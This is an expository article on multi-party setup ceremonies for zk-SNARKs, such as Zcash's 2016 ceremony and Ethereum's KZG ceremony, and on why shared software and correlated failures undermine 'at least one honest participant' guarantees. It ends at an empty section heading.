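# When "at least one honest participant" fails: shared causes and duplicated identities

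## What a one-honest-participant guarantee promises

A one-honest guarantee promises that a procedure is secure if at least one participant is honest, whatever the others do. Cryptographers use such guarantees when several parties must produce something together and the people who will rely on the result have no single party they all trust. The best-known case is the setup ceremony, in which participants take turns mixing secret random numbers into the public parameters of a proof system, so that nobody knows the combined secret. *SoK* (Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, 2025), a survey of the practice, found more than forty ceremonies. Some systems that depend on them have billions of dollars at stake.

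### Why some proof systems need a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user of Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, can prove that she owns the coins she is spending without showing which coins or how many. Thousands of computers may have to check each proof, so it has to be short and quick to verify. The most efficient zero-knowledge proof systems, which belong to a family called zk-SNARKs, need public parameters that someone must first compute from a secret number.

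*How do trusted setups work?* (Vitalik Buterin, 2022) explains the need through one component of these systems, the polynomial commitment. To commit to a list of data, a user treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and combines them with a list of public values into one short value. This value binds her to the data, and she can later prove facts about it. If the public values are unrelated to one another, a verifier has to go through all of them for every proof, because altering one makes the same commitment stand for different data. If each public value comes from the previous one by the same hidden multiplier s, the verifier can use that relation instead, and the check takes the same time regardless of how much data there is. The public values therefore encode 1, s, s², s³, .... Papers often write the secret as the Greek letter tau and call the list "powers of tau".

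Each power of s appears only as an exponent of g, a fixed element of a mathematical group. For example, the published entry for s² is g^(s²). Raising to a power is easy in this group, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the exponent is infeasible for today's computers.

Someone who does know s can make one commitment stand for many different lists of data. *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) warns that in proof systems generally, if the setup's secrets leak, a malicious party may be able to produce convincing proofs of false statements. In Zcash, that party could counterfeit coins. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* (2016), in which Zcash's founder Zooko Wilcox describes the currency's first ceremony, says counterfeiting is the only harm, and that a holder of the secret could not violate other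 people's privacy or steal their coins. But Zcash conceals amounts, so the counterfeits might go unnoticed.

### How a ceremony works

One person could compute the list and promise to forget s. A ceremony divides the secret among many people instead.

1. The list starts with s = 1, which everyone knows.
2. Participant i takes the current list, draws a private random number tᵢ, and raises the entry for s to the power tᵢ, the entry for s² to the power tᵢ², and so on. The result is a valid list for the new secret s·tᵢ, and the participant never needed to know s.
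3. The participant publishes the new list with a proof that the update was well formed, deletes tᵢ, and the next participant begins.

One such turn is a contribution. After n contributions the combined secret is the product t₁·t₂·…·tₙ.

In a small example, three participants, Ana, Ben and Chloe, use the prime 23 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so we can reduce exponents modulo 11. The list has only two entries, 2^s and 2^(s²).

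| Turn | Private number | Published list | Combined secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Ana | 3 | 8, 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 16, 9 | 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11 |
| Chloe | 7 | 18, 8 | 4 × 7 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11 |

Ben received 8 and 6. He raised 8 to the power 5 and 6 to the power 25, both modulo 23, and got 16 and 9.

Suppose Ana and Chloe collude. Together they know 3 × 7 = 21, or 10 modulo 11, so the combined secret is 10 times Ben's number, modulo 11. As Ben's number ranges from 1 to 10, the product takes each of those values exactly once, so Ana and Chloe can't narrow down the secret from their own two numbers. In a group this small they could find it by trying all ten exponents against the published list, but Ethereum's ceremony used a group whose order is a 77-digit prime.

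Now suppose somebody learns that the secret s is 6. A commitment to the polynomial 2 + x is 2² × 18, which is 3 modulo 23. A commitment to 5 + x² is 2⁵ × 8, which is also 3. They match because both polynomials equal 8 modulo 11 at x = 6. Anyone who knows the secret can construct as many such polynomials as she likes, show the commitment 3, and claim whichever data suit her. She can't do this without the secret, because the difference of two such polynomials, here x² − x + 3, is zero at s, so a method for finding colliding pairs would also find s.

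The update proofs prevent a cruder kind of cheating. Chloe might discard Ben's list and publish a new one built from her own secret, say 8. Her list (3, 6) would be well formed, and she would know the whole secret. Real ceremonies use elliptic curves with a pairing, a function that lets anyone compare products of hidden exponents without learning them. Chloe has to publish h^t, where h is a fixed element of a second group and t is the number she claims to have used. Verifiers check that the old secret times t equals the new one. In the honest run, 4 × 7 = 6 modulo 11. To pass with her substitute list, she would need h^(8/4), but she does not know the 4. A similar check confirms that the entries are successive powers of one number. A final check rules out t = 0, which would erase every earlier contribution.

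### The exact guarantee

When it announced its ceremony, the Ethereum Foundation (2023) said that the parameters are secure as long as a single participant successfully conceals their secret. *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise version of this guarantee for Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK with very short proofs. Groth16's setup has a general phase that builds powers of a secret and a second phase that fits the parameters to a particular kind of statement. If the parameters pass the ceremony's verification and each phase includes at least one honest update, an adversary that controls every other participant cannot convince an honest verifier of a statement unless it knows a witness, meaning the private data that make the statement true. The security proof assumes that certain discrete-logarithm problems are hard and models the adversary and the hash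 function in idealised form. Groth16 proofs reveal nothing about the witness even if no update was honest, as long as the parameters pass verification.

The guarantee requires an honest participant in each phase, and in early 2026 two live systems accepted false proofs because nobody had contributed to the second. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the failure to a placeholder in the standard software, which sets two parameters to the same public value and relies on a contribution to separate them. While they are equal, a forger can pass verification for any claim by copying two elements of the proof from the published key and choosing the third to cancel the term for the public claim. An attacker took 2.9 ether from a privacy pool called Veil. At Foom, a lottery, friendly hackers removed the funds before a thief could. zkSecurity put the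 sum at about $1.5 million, while Rekt News' *Default Settings* (2026) put it at $2.26 million.

Many ceremonies also end with a random beacon, a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as one computed from a future Bitcoin block. It stops the last participant from steering the result. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, still treated the beacon as necessary for security, but Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that Groth16 is safe without it. A beacon cannot keep s secret if every participant is malicious, although Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon protects the protocol even then. The beacon's value is public, so participants who pooled all their numbers could multiply it in and get the combined secret.

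The guarantee also covers only the secret, not mistakes in the proof system around it. Because of an error in the academic paper behind them, Zcash's 2016 parameters included superfluous elements that anyone who had them could have used to turn one valid proof into proofs of false statements. This would have been possible even if all six participants had acted flawlessly. According to Wang and colleagues, Zcash engineers found the flaw in March 2018 and disclosed it in February 2019, after the network had moved to new parameters, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

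### What makes a contribution honest

Formal definitions call a participant honest if they follow the protocol. For a setup ceremony that comes down to three requirements on the contribution:

- The secret was unpredictable. If Ben's random number generator could only ever produce 5 or 9, Ana and Chloe would have two candidates for the combined secret, 6 and 2, and the published list would tell them which is right, since 2⁶ is 18 and 2² is not. Bottinelli notes that a flaw of this sort would make the whole computation worthless even if all participants behaved honestly.
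- Nobody else obtained the secret while it existed, whether from the participant or from the machine.
- The participant deleted it. This is harder than it sounds. A program that finishes with a variable usually leaves its content in memory, and compilers have been known to drop an explicit command to erase it because nothing later in the program uses the result.

This list does not include good character. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer and one of the six participants of 2016, wrote that the Zcash secret would leak only if all six colluded or were compromised, and he stressed the second possibility (he later took the account down while he dealt with questions about it). CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* reports that he put his chance of having avoided compromise at between 50% and 90%. Todd was a known sceptic of the ceremony and had bought a new computer for it. If malware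 copied his number anyway, he counts as a failed participant, just as if he had sold it. Conversely, a would-be thief makes an honest contribution if he draws a good random number and permanently loses it before anyone copies it.

Once the number is gone, nothing that happens to the participant afterwards matters. Bribery or arrest a year later cannot bring it back.

### What the public record can and cannot show

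Most ceremonies publish a transcript, a record of the contributions and their proofs. Anyone can use it to confirm that each update builds on the one before, that no contribution was zero, and that the final list consists of powers of one number. If participants signed their contributions, anyone can also check which key signed each one. Someone who distrusts the other participants can therefore take part, delete their own number, and look for their contribution in the transcript. If they do this properly, they don't need to trust any other participant.

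Everyone else cannot tell from the transcript whether any participant was honest. If Ben had emailed his 5 to Ana before deleting it, every published value in the table above would be the same. Wang and colleagues note that cryptography cannot in general prove that someone has deleted a secret, because digital data are easy to copy (they set aside some theoretical schemes that use quantum computers). Observers also cannot use the transcript to detect a weak random number generator or rule out collusion. Organisers therefore add other evidence, such as video, witnesses and the physical destruction of computers. But Wilcox acknowledged that all six participants could have staged the whole performance, "video footage and all", while secretly keeping copies.

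### Two ceremonies

Zcash held its ceremony on 22 and 23 October 2016 with six participants, among them Wilcox, Todd and an employee of the security firm NCC Group. They worked in six different places, on newly bought computers that were never connected to a network, and carried messages to and from them on write-once DVDs. All six ran the same software. *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) describes the protocol they used. Unlike the single-turn procedure above, it took several rounds and required a fixed group to stay to the end, which is why the group was so small.

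Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments, held its KZG ceremony from 13 January to 8 August 2023. The parameters serve a commitment scheme named after its inventors, Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Ethereum uses the scheme to commit to large batches of data that other services post there, and according to *KZG Ceremony FAQs*, an attacker with the secret could make arbitrary claims about those data. Each turn took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, and a server run by the Ethereum Foundation passed the lists along and checked each update. Ethereum's *KZG Ceremony Specs* called for four separate lists, the longest with 32,768 powers. The Ethereum Foundation counted 141,416 contributions, the most for any ceremony of the kind at the time. This figure counts contributions, not people, and is reassuring only if the contributions would not all fail for the same reason.

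### The same promise in other designs

Some anonymity networks pass messages through a chain of servers, each of which shuffles a batch before sending it on. One server that keeps its shuffle secret is enough to break the link between sender and recipient. Other systems accept claims unchecked and rely on observers to object. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to setup ceremonies. A program on a blockchain accepts an updated list without testing whether its entries are successive powers, and any user who finds that they are not can submit a short proof and have the update reversed. The one honest party must therefore check the updates, rather than keep a secret as the honest server does.

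## Where independence enters the argument

A one-honest guarantee is conditional. The theorem of Kohlweiss and colleagues covers only ceremonies with an honest update in every phase, and it gives no estimate of how many real ceremonies meet that condition.

People who rely on the parameters need such an estimate. The usual case for trusting a long list of participants runs like this:

1. If at least one contribution in each phase was honest, nobody can forge a proof.
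2. An honest contribution is one whose secret the adversary could neither predict nor obtain.
3. Each participant had some probability p, well below 1, of failing to make an honest contribution.
4. The participants' failures were independent, so the probability that all N of them failed is p^N.
5. For a large N this is close to zero, so at least one contribution was almost certainly honest.

Premise 1 is the theorem. Premise 2 requires a secret that is independent of everything the adversary knows, and premise 4 requires failures that are independent of one another. A participant can protect her own secret with a good random number generator and careful deletion. She can do little about premise 4 because it concerns the whole group, and the protocol does nothing to ensure it.

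Someone who contributed honestly to every phase needs only premise 1. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that she can even skip the part of the transcript before her own update, since their proof allows the chain to start from any list. Everyone else depends on premises 3 and 4.

### One unknown number hides the product

Ana and Chloe could not narrow down the secret without Ben's number, and the same reasoning applies for any prime q. Let a be the nonzero product of everyone else's numbers, and let t be the honest participant's number, which is equally likely to be any of the q − 1 nonzero values modulo q. Only t = v/a produces a given combined secret v, so each v has probability 1/(q − 1) whatever a is, even if the adversary picked it.

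This argument fails if t depends on a. Suppose Ana's and Ben's computers start their random number generators from the same seed and so draw the same t. Ben's number is still uniform, because every value would come up equally often over many ceremonies. But if Ana is dishonest, she learns Ben's number by looking at her own. Even if both are honest, their joint factor is t², which modulo 11 can only be 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9.

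If the adversary can narrow t down to 2^k equally likely values (k bits of entropy), 2^k candidates for the combined secret remain. Weak secrets from several participants do not add up to a strong one, because the adversary can test guesses against each participant's published h^t separately. Two 40-bit secrets take at most 2 × 2^40 = 2^41 guesses, while a single 80-bit secret could take 2^80.

Participants who come after the honest one have some information about t because they see the published list. The last of them can use it to steer the result a little. In the earlier example with modulus 23, Chloe received a list that began with 16, and before choosing her number she could work out what each of the ten possibilities would turn the 16 into: 16, 3, 2, 9, 6, 4, 18, 12, 8 or 13. Seven of them would give her an even entry if she wanted one. In a real group, she could fix k bits of a published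 value by trying about 2^k numbers.

A random beacon is meant to remove this bias, which Kohlweiss and colleagues showed to be harmless for Groth16. Roughly, each number Chloe tries leads to a combined secret she does not know. A million tries can raise her chance of hitting a secret with some rare weakness at most a millionfold, and that chance is still negligible in a group whose order has 77 digits. The toy group is too small for this argument, since she would recognise the entry 2 as g itself and know that the secret was 1. To choose the combined secret outright, she would have to divide out Ben's number, which she does not have. The bias would be a serious flaw in a protocol whose output has to be fair, such as a lottery draw.

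### From many participants to one honest one

Write F₁, F₂, … for the events that participant 1, participant 2 and so on fail. The probability that all of them fail is always

P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₁ and F₂) × …

If the failures are independent, conditioning on earlier failures changes nothing, so every factor is p and the product is p^N. If they are dependent, the later factors can be as high as 1, and without further assumptions the only safe upper bound on the product is the smallest individual failure probability. For example, if a hundred participants each fail half the time, and always on the same occasions, the probability that they all fail is 1/2, the same as for one participant.

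In a two-phase setup, most of the risk tends to come from the phase with fewer contributors. If the first phase has 176 contributors, the second has six, and each contributor fails independently with probability p = 0.5, the probability that at least one phase lacks an honest contribution is about 0.0156, almost all of it from the second phase.

Now add a common cause, such as a bug in software that everyone runs. It occurs with probability c and defeats every participant. With probability 1 − c it is absent and the participants fail independently. Therefore

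P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)p^N.

The following figures use c = 0.001 and p = 0.5, the pessimistic end of Peter Todd's estimate for his own part in the 2016 Zcash ceremony.

| Participants | Independent failures only | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0166 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00198 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00100 |
| 176 | about 10⁻⁵³ | 0.00100 |

The common cause hardly matters with six participants, but with twenty it accounts for nearly all the risk, so adding more participants barely reduces it. The organisers of a ceremony with 176 participants would reduce the risk more by halving c, the probability of the common cause, than by inviting another hundred thousand people.

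The common cause becomes the larger part of the risk at about N = log c / log p, where p^N = c. That is ten participants here, or three if each participant fails only one time in ten. Additional participants therefore stop helping sooner when each one is more reliable.

### Circumstances that raise everyone's risk

Many shared causes make failure more likely but not certain. For example, confusing instructions for deleting the secret may mislead only some participants. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The paper defines an input's intensity as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Separately written programs fail independently on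 any given input, but generally not on an input drawn at random.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. A single coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give.

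The same reasoning applies to a ceremony. Let Q be each participant's failure probability under the circumstances they share, and suppose they fail independently once those circumstances are fixed. Then all N fail with probability Q^N, and averaging over the circumstances gives

P(all fail) = E[Q^N] ≥ (E[Q])^N.

The inequality holds because x^N is a convex function, and with two or more participants it becomes an equality only if Q never varies. For two participants, the gap is exactly the variance of Q. As the number of participants increases, the gap grows quickly relative to the value the independence formula gives. With the coin probabilities, six participants all fail with probability 0.0254 instead of 0.0156. For twenty participants, the true probability is nineteen times the value from the formula.

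As N grows, E[Q^N] approaches the probability that Q = 1. In the coin example Q never exceeds 0.6, so adding enough participants can make the risk arbitrarily small. In the table the risk never falls below 0.001, because with that probability every participant was certain to fail. For a very long list of participants, the risk therefore depends mostly on whether any circumstance would make all of them certain to fail.

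A low average failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. 99% of the time, the input is one that every program handles correctly. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336. The actual probability is 0.0037, more than a hundred times as high. Once one program has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input is 64%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is hard.

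Littlewood and colleagues also distinguish independent development from independent failure. Early advocates of N-version programming tended to assume that if the teams did not talk to one another, their programs would fail independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams work completely separately, but their programs' failures are still correlated because the same inputs are easy or hard for every team. Ceremony participants who have never met and live on different continents are in a similar position if they follow the same instructions and run the same code.

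The formula is hard to apply in practice. To estimate how the intensity varies, a software engineer needs many separately written programs and a record of which inputs make them fail. Someone studying ceremonies usually cannot observe the failures at all, because a leaked secret leaves the transcript unchanged. The values of c and Q in any such calculation are therefore judgements.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

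Even if an auditor could observe failures and found that every pair of participants failed together exactly as often as independence predicts, all N participants might still fail together far more often than p^N.

Whether Ana, Ben and Chloe fail depends on the tosses of two fair coins. Ana fails if the first coin lands tails, Ben fails if the second lands tails, and Chloe fails if the two coins match.

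| First coin | Second coin | Who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| Tails | Heads | Ana |
| Heads | Tails | Ben |
| Heads | Heads | Chloe |

Each participant fails half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as two independent participants would. But all three fail together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected under independence. If Chloe instead fails when the coins differ, the individual and pairwise rates stay the same, but the three never fail together. The auditor could not tell from the pairwise rates which case applied.

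The discrepancy gets worse in larger groups. Seven fair coins have 127 non-empty subsets. Each of 127 participants gets a different subset and fails if it contains an even number of heads. Any two participants fail independently, but all of them fail when every coin lands tails, which has probability 1/128. If all the failures were fully independent, the probability that everyone fails would be 2⁻¹²⁷.

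### Listing what can fail together

If neither a count of participants nor a table of pairwise correlations is enough, one alternative is to list the groups that could fail together. Hirt and Maurer did this in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), for protocols in which several parties compute something jointly without revealing their inputs. Earlier work had assumed that the adversary could corrupt any k parties. They instead use an adversary structure, a list of every set of parties the adversary might be able to corrupt. If a set is on the list, so are all its subsets.

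A one-honest guarantee holds against a given structure as long as the structure's list does not include the full set of participants. The protocols that Hirt and Maurer studied require stronger conditions. If corrupted parties only pool what they see, no two sets on the list may together cover all participants. If corrupted parties can also break the rules, no three sets on the list may together cover all participants.

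In *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005) apply the idea to networks of computers. They call the assumption of independent faults unrealistic, citing the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread only on Windows, and an early internet worm that spread only on Unix. An attacker who has found a weakness in one platform can attack other machines on it almost as easily as the first. Desmedt and colleagues therefore colour each computer by its operating system and let the adversary corrupt any number of computers, as long as they have at most k colours between them. A ceremony with a thousand participants on three operating systems would survive an attacker who can break two of the systems, but not one who can break all three. If every computer has its own colour, the model reduces to the old one, in which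 only the number of corrupted computers matters.

Junqueira and Marzullo handle dependent failures in distributed systems by looking for cores. A core is a minimal group of processes in which at least one member stays correct under every pattern of failures the designer allows for, so its members alone would be enough for a one-honest guarantee.

Colours represent one kind of dependence at a time, but a participant depends on software, a chip and an operator at once. Minimal cut sets, which safety engineers use to study how industrial plants and aircraft fail, can represent all of these together. In the following example, a participant fails if any of her suppliers fails. Operators count as suppliers, and their failures include carelessness and collusion.

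| Participant | Software | Chip | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Software 1 | Chip 1 | Operator 1 |
| Ben | Software 1 | Chip 2 | Operator 2 |
| Chloe | Software 1 | Chip 3 | Operator 3 |
| David | Software 2 | Chip 1 | Operator 4 |
| Emma | Software 3 | Chip 2 | Operator 4 |

No single failure defeats all five participants. But a failure of Software 1 defeats Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a failure of Operator 4 defeats David and Emma, so these two failures form a minimal cut set, the only one of size two. There are six of size three, including the set of all three software packages, the set of all three chips, and the set of Chip 1, Chip 2 and Operator 3.

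Suppose each of the ten suppliers fails independently with probability 0.01. Each participant then fails with probability about 0.03. If the five participants were also independent, the risk of total failure would be 1 in 43 million. The true risk is about 1 in 9,400, and nearly all of it comes from Software 1 and Operator 4 both failing.

The smallest cut set is never larger than the number of suppliers in the least diverse layer. Every participant uses a supplier in that layer, so if all of those suppliers fail, every participant fails, which makes those suppliers a cut set. In the example, the software and chip layers each have three suppliers, so the smallest cut set can have at most three members. It has only two because it combines suppliers from different layers.

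A thousand new participants who choose from the same three software packages therefore cannot raise the size of the smallest cut set above three. If they all use Software 1, the size does not change. A single newcomer with her own software, chip and operator would raise it from two to three. The bound assumes that each participant relies on one supplier per layer. A participant who properly combines the output of two random number generators fails in that layer only if both generators fail, so the one-honest guarantee also applies within her own setup.

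### When an attacker chooses the cause

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies, but an attacker looks for the inputs most likely to cause failures. With the coin probabilities, six participants all fail 2.5% of the time on average, but an attacker who can bring about the worse condition raises this to 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The effect is much larger in the example from Littlewood and colleagues, where the hardest input comes up 0.45% of the time and makes 70% of programs fail. An attacker who can submit that input at will raises the probability that two programs fail together from 0.0037 to 0.49.

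The same goes for c. One in a thousand might be a fair estimate of the chance that a popular library contains an accidental bug that ruins everyone's secrets, but it is of little use against an attacker who can plant such a bug. In that case it makes more sense to compare the cost of the cheapest cut set with what a forger could steal. The cheapest cut set need not be the smallest, since four careless volunteers may be easier to compromise than one chip manufacturer. The size of the smallest cut set is a good measure of protection only when the failures are about equally hard to cause.

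Adversary structures contain no probabilities, which makes them better suited to modeling attackers. But an analyst still has to decide which sets to leave out. If she omits the simultaneous failure of all three software packages because it seems unlikely, she has made an unstated probability estimate.

### Diversity, independence and majority votes

Diversity means that participants differ in how they are made or run, while independence is a property of their failures. Either can exist without the other. Eckhardt and Lee note that hardware designers have long treated redundant components as independent, reasoning that they share no design faults and fail mainly by wearing out separately. Two participants with different operating systems, chips and owners can still fail together if both use the same faulty cryptographic library.

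Diversity can make joint failure less likely than independence would. A development method's difficulty on an input is the chance that a program made with it fails on that input. Littlewood and colleagues show that if two programs come from different methods, the probability that both fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the methods' difficulties. The covariance is negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose Ana fails with probability 0.4 under one of two equally likely conditions and 0.6 under the other, and Ben the reverse. Both fail with probability 0.24, compared with 0.25 if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

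They also report that if three methods are equally good on average, and a system of five programs fails only when all five do, it is better to split the programs 2, 2 and 1 among the methods than 3, 1 and 1. By the same logic, ceremony organisers with three comparable software packages should spread participants across them as evenly as possible. However, pairing a program with a very different one that fails much more often can be less reliable than pairing it with a second program made with the same, better method.

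These results apply to systems that need only one member to succeed. A majority vote needs more than half, and diversity among the members can make it less reliable. Suppose a die roll determines who fails, and each of three participants fails on two of the six faces.

| How the failures fall | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail on 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each fails independently with probability 1/3 | 1/27 | 7/27 |
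| Ana fails on 1 or 2, Ben on 2 or 3, Chloe on 1 or 3 | 0 | 1/2 |

The arrangement in the last row is perfect for a one-honest guarantee but the worst of the three for a vote. Littlewood and colleagues warn of the same effect in software, where a majority-of-three system built with three different methods can be less reliable than one that runs three copies of the same program.

Adding a contributor to a ceremony can never raise the probability that everyone fails, but adding a voter can make a vote less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of voters grows, the failure probability approaches the probability that Q exceeds 0.5, plus half the probability that it equals 0.5. They construct one case in which seven programs are better than any other number, and another in which 60% of programs fail on certain inputs and enlarging the panel always makes the system worse. With 21 voters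 and Q = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 83% of the time, but all 21 fail together only about once in 46,000 times.

For this reason, findings about correlated votes do not transfer directly to ceremonies. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if AI models' errors are all equally correlated, even the best rule for combining their answers has an error rate that stays above a fixed positive level, however many models are added. In their setup Q is never exactly 1, so the chance that every model errs at once still shrinks towards zero as models are added.

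Voting still helps when failures are correlated, but less than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for programs that each fail on about 1 in 5,000 inputs, using a distribution of intensities that they chose for lack of field data. Voting among five programs reduced the failure probability about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicted more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, instead of the five needed under independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of programs written by AI agents. The programs failed together on 429 test inputs, where independence predicted about 115, but majority votes of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

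## Shared software

The six participants in Zcash's 2016 ceremony worked in different places on computers they had bought separately, but they all started them from copies of the same disc. It contained an operating system and the program that drew each participant's secret number and applied it to the parameters. A bug or backdoor in that program could have compromised all six participants at once, so the disc by itself was a minimal cut set.

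### How one program can defeat everyone who runs it

A program can make a contribution insecure by generating a predictable secret, leaking the secret or failing to erase it. In each case, the transcript can still pass every check.

A bad random draw does the most damage, because an attacker can exploit it from anywhere. Suppose the attacker changes the program so that it adds one to the last digit of the first entry in the list it receives, and uses the result in place of a random number. Ana, Ben and Chloe all run this program in the same small group as before, with the prime 23, g = 2 and exponents reduced modulo 11.

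| Turn | List received | Number used | List published | Combined secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 2 | 3 | 8, 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 8, 6 | 9 | 9, 8 | 3 × 9 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11 |
| Chloe | 9, 8 | 10 | 18, 8 | 5 × 10 = 50, which is 6 modulo 11 |

Every update is valid, and the final list happens to be the same as when the three chose their numbers honestly. But anyone who knows the rule can read 2, 8 and 9 from the transcript, work out that the numbers were 3, 9 and 10, and multiply them to get the combined secret. A real attacker would use a hash of the list and a hidden key instead of the last digit, so that the numbers looked random to everyone else. Ana, Ben and Chloe could not protect the secret by wiping or destroying their machines.

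A program can also draw a good number and then leak it. It can send the number to the attacker if the machine is online, or hide it in messages that the participant has to pass on if the machine is isolated. For example, some protocols make a participant prove that she knows her number t by publishing z = r + c·t, where c is public and r should be a fresh random number. If the program picks an r that the attacker can predict, he can calculate t as (z − r)/c, and the proof still verifies.

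Failing to erase the number is less dangerous than a rigged draw, since the attacker still has to get hold of each participant's machine. It raises Q, the failure probability that the participants share, whereas a rigged draw sets Q to 1 for everyone who runs the program. Either fault can be accidental, and a faulty random number generator chosen in good faith can do as much harm as a backdoor.

### Peter Todd's objection

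Peter Todd, the sceptical Bitcoin developer among the six participants, had raised the problem publicly with Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, a few weeks before the ceremony. In his account of the event, Todd called the identical software a "massive single point of failure". He wrote that the ceremony was "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing" until someone independently audited how Zcash's developers built the disc, and he knew of nobody who had.

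His own precautions show how little a participant can do about this. He removed the laptop's wireless adapter and storage drives before switching it on, then ran the computation in a rented car while driving around British Columbia, with the laptop in a box lined with aluminium foil. This made it harder for someone to tamper with the machine or pick up its signals, but it did not protect against the program itself. When the program asked him to type a random string for extra entropy, he mashed the keys. He had not seen the source code, so he could not tell what the program did with the string, and a doctored program could have ignored it.

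Todd also worried that an attacker might already have compromised his travel laptop and could make it burn something other than the official software to the disc. He saw no way to solve either problem at the time. He relied on the disc being write-once, so that someone could check its contents later, though he wondered whether such a disc is really impossible to alter.

### What reproducible builds and write-once discs could repair

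Participants normally run a compiled program, not the source code that people read, and an attacker can tamper with the program while it is being built. Electric Coin Company's *Deterministic Builds in Zcash* describes the fear that attackers will infect the build process and so reach every user through one officially signed update. With a deterministic, or reproducible, build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A sceptic can therefore rebuild the program and compare its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with that of the official version.

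Rebuilding the program from its source code would reveal whether someone had swapped the program after the developers wrote it. It would not reveal a backdoor in the source code, compiler or operating system, because every rebuild would include the backdoor too. Rebuilding also helps only if someone does it.

The 2016 build was hard to reproduce. In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd said that the build script specified the "stable" version of the Rust compiler instead of a numbered one. Once Rust's developers released a new stable version, the same script would use a different compiler. A link in the build system was also broken. The compiler was only a day old, and the disc included a Linux system with hundreds of megabytes of compiled code that nobody could realistically take apart and check.

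Electric Coin Company explained that write-once discs carried messages to and from the isolated computers so that an attacker who took over one of them could not erase the evidence of how he got in. If someone later found a bug in a DVD drive, for example, investigators could search the old discs for data that exploited it. But a doctored program like the one in the table would leave nothing unusual on the message discs. The evidence would be in the code on the boot disc, and someone would have to find it there.

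Both measures work only after the fact. If an auditor had found a backdoor a year later, Zcash could have replaced its parameters, but it could not have undone any counterfeiting that had already happened.

Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* reports on one station, examined by NCC Group, the security firm whose employee took part under the name Moses Spears. The firm started a second computer from an exact copy of the ceremony disc and attacked it. The only attack that worked used direct memory access, which lets a plugged-in device read a computer's memory, and it recovered only part of the memory. NCC Group also examined the boot discs and found no malicious processes or attempts to use the network. It concluded that its station had not been compromised, although Electric Coin Company cautioned that no audit can prove this.

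One advantage of shared software is that a thorough examination of one disc would count for all six, if they really were identical. However, a search for malicious processes and network traffic would be more likely to catch a program that sends the secret out than one that draws a guessable number. To rule out a guessable number, someone has to read the code and confirm that the participants ran that same code.

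Todd had similarly argued that some stations should destroy their computers and others should preserve them for forensic examination. Since all six ran the same program, traces of an undeleted secret on one computer would have suggested that the others might not have deleted theirs either.

Todd became more critical over time. He took his account down while questions about the builds remained open, and wrote that he did not think the setup should be called a multi-party computation. In the later talk, he described the six stations as "essentially one party, one piece of software that we all ran". He said he might now prefer a setup run by a single party who openly asks for trust.

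Six participants who use the same disc protect no better than one against a flaw in the disc, but they still protect better against theft, carelessness and collusion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the disc has a 10% chance of being bad and that each participant otherwise fails independently half the time. A single participant would then fail with probability 0.55, and all six would fail with probability 0.11. On these assumptions, the disc accounts for most of the risk that remains with six participants, and the public could not tell this from the number of participants alone.

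For Zcash's next setup ceremony, some participants took more care over the program. In *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, str4d describes building it on two machines and checking that the hashes matched before using it. The match is good evidence that nobody had tampered with just one of the machines, but the check could not detect flaws in the source code they both compiled.

### The software behind the KZG ceremony

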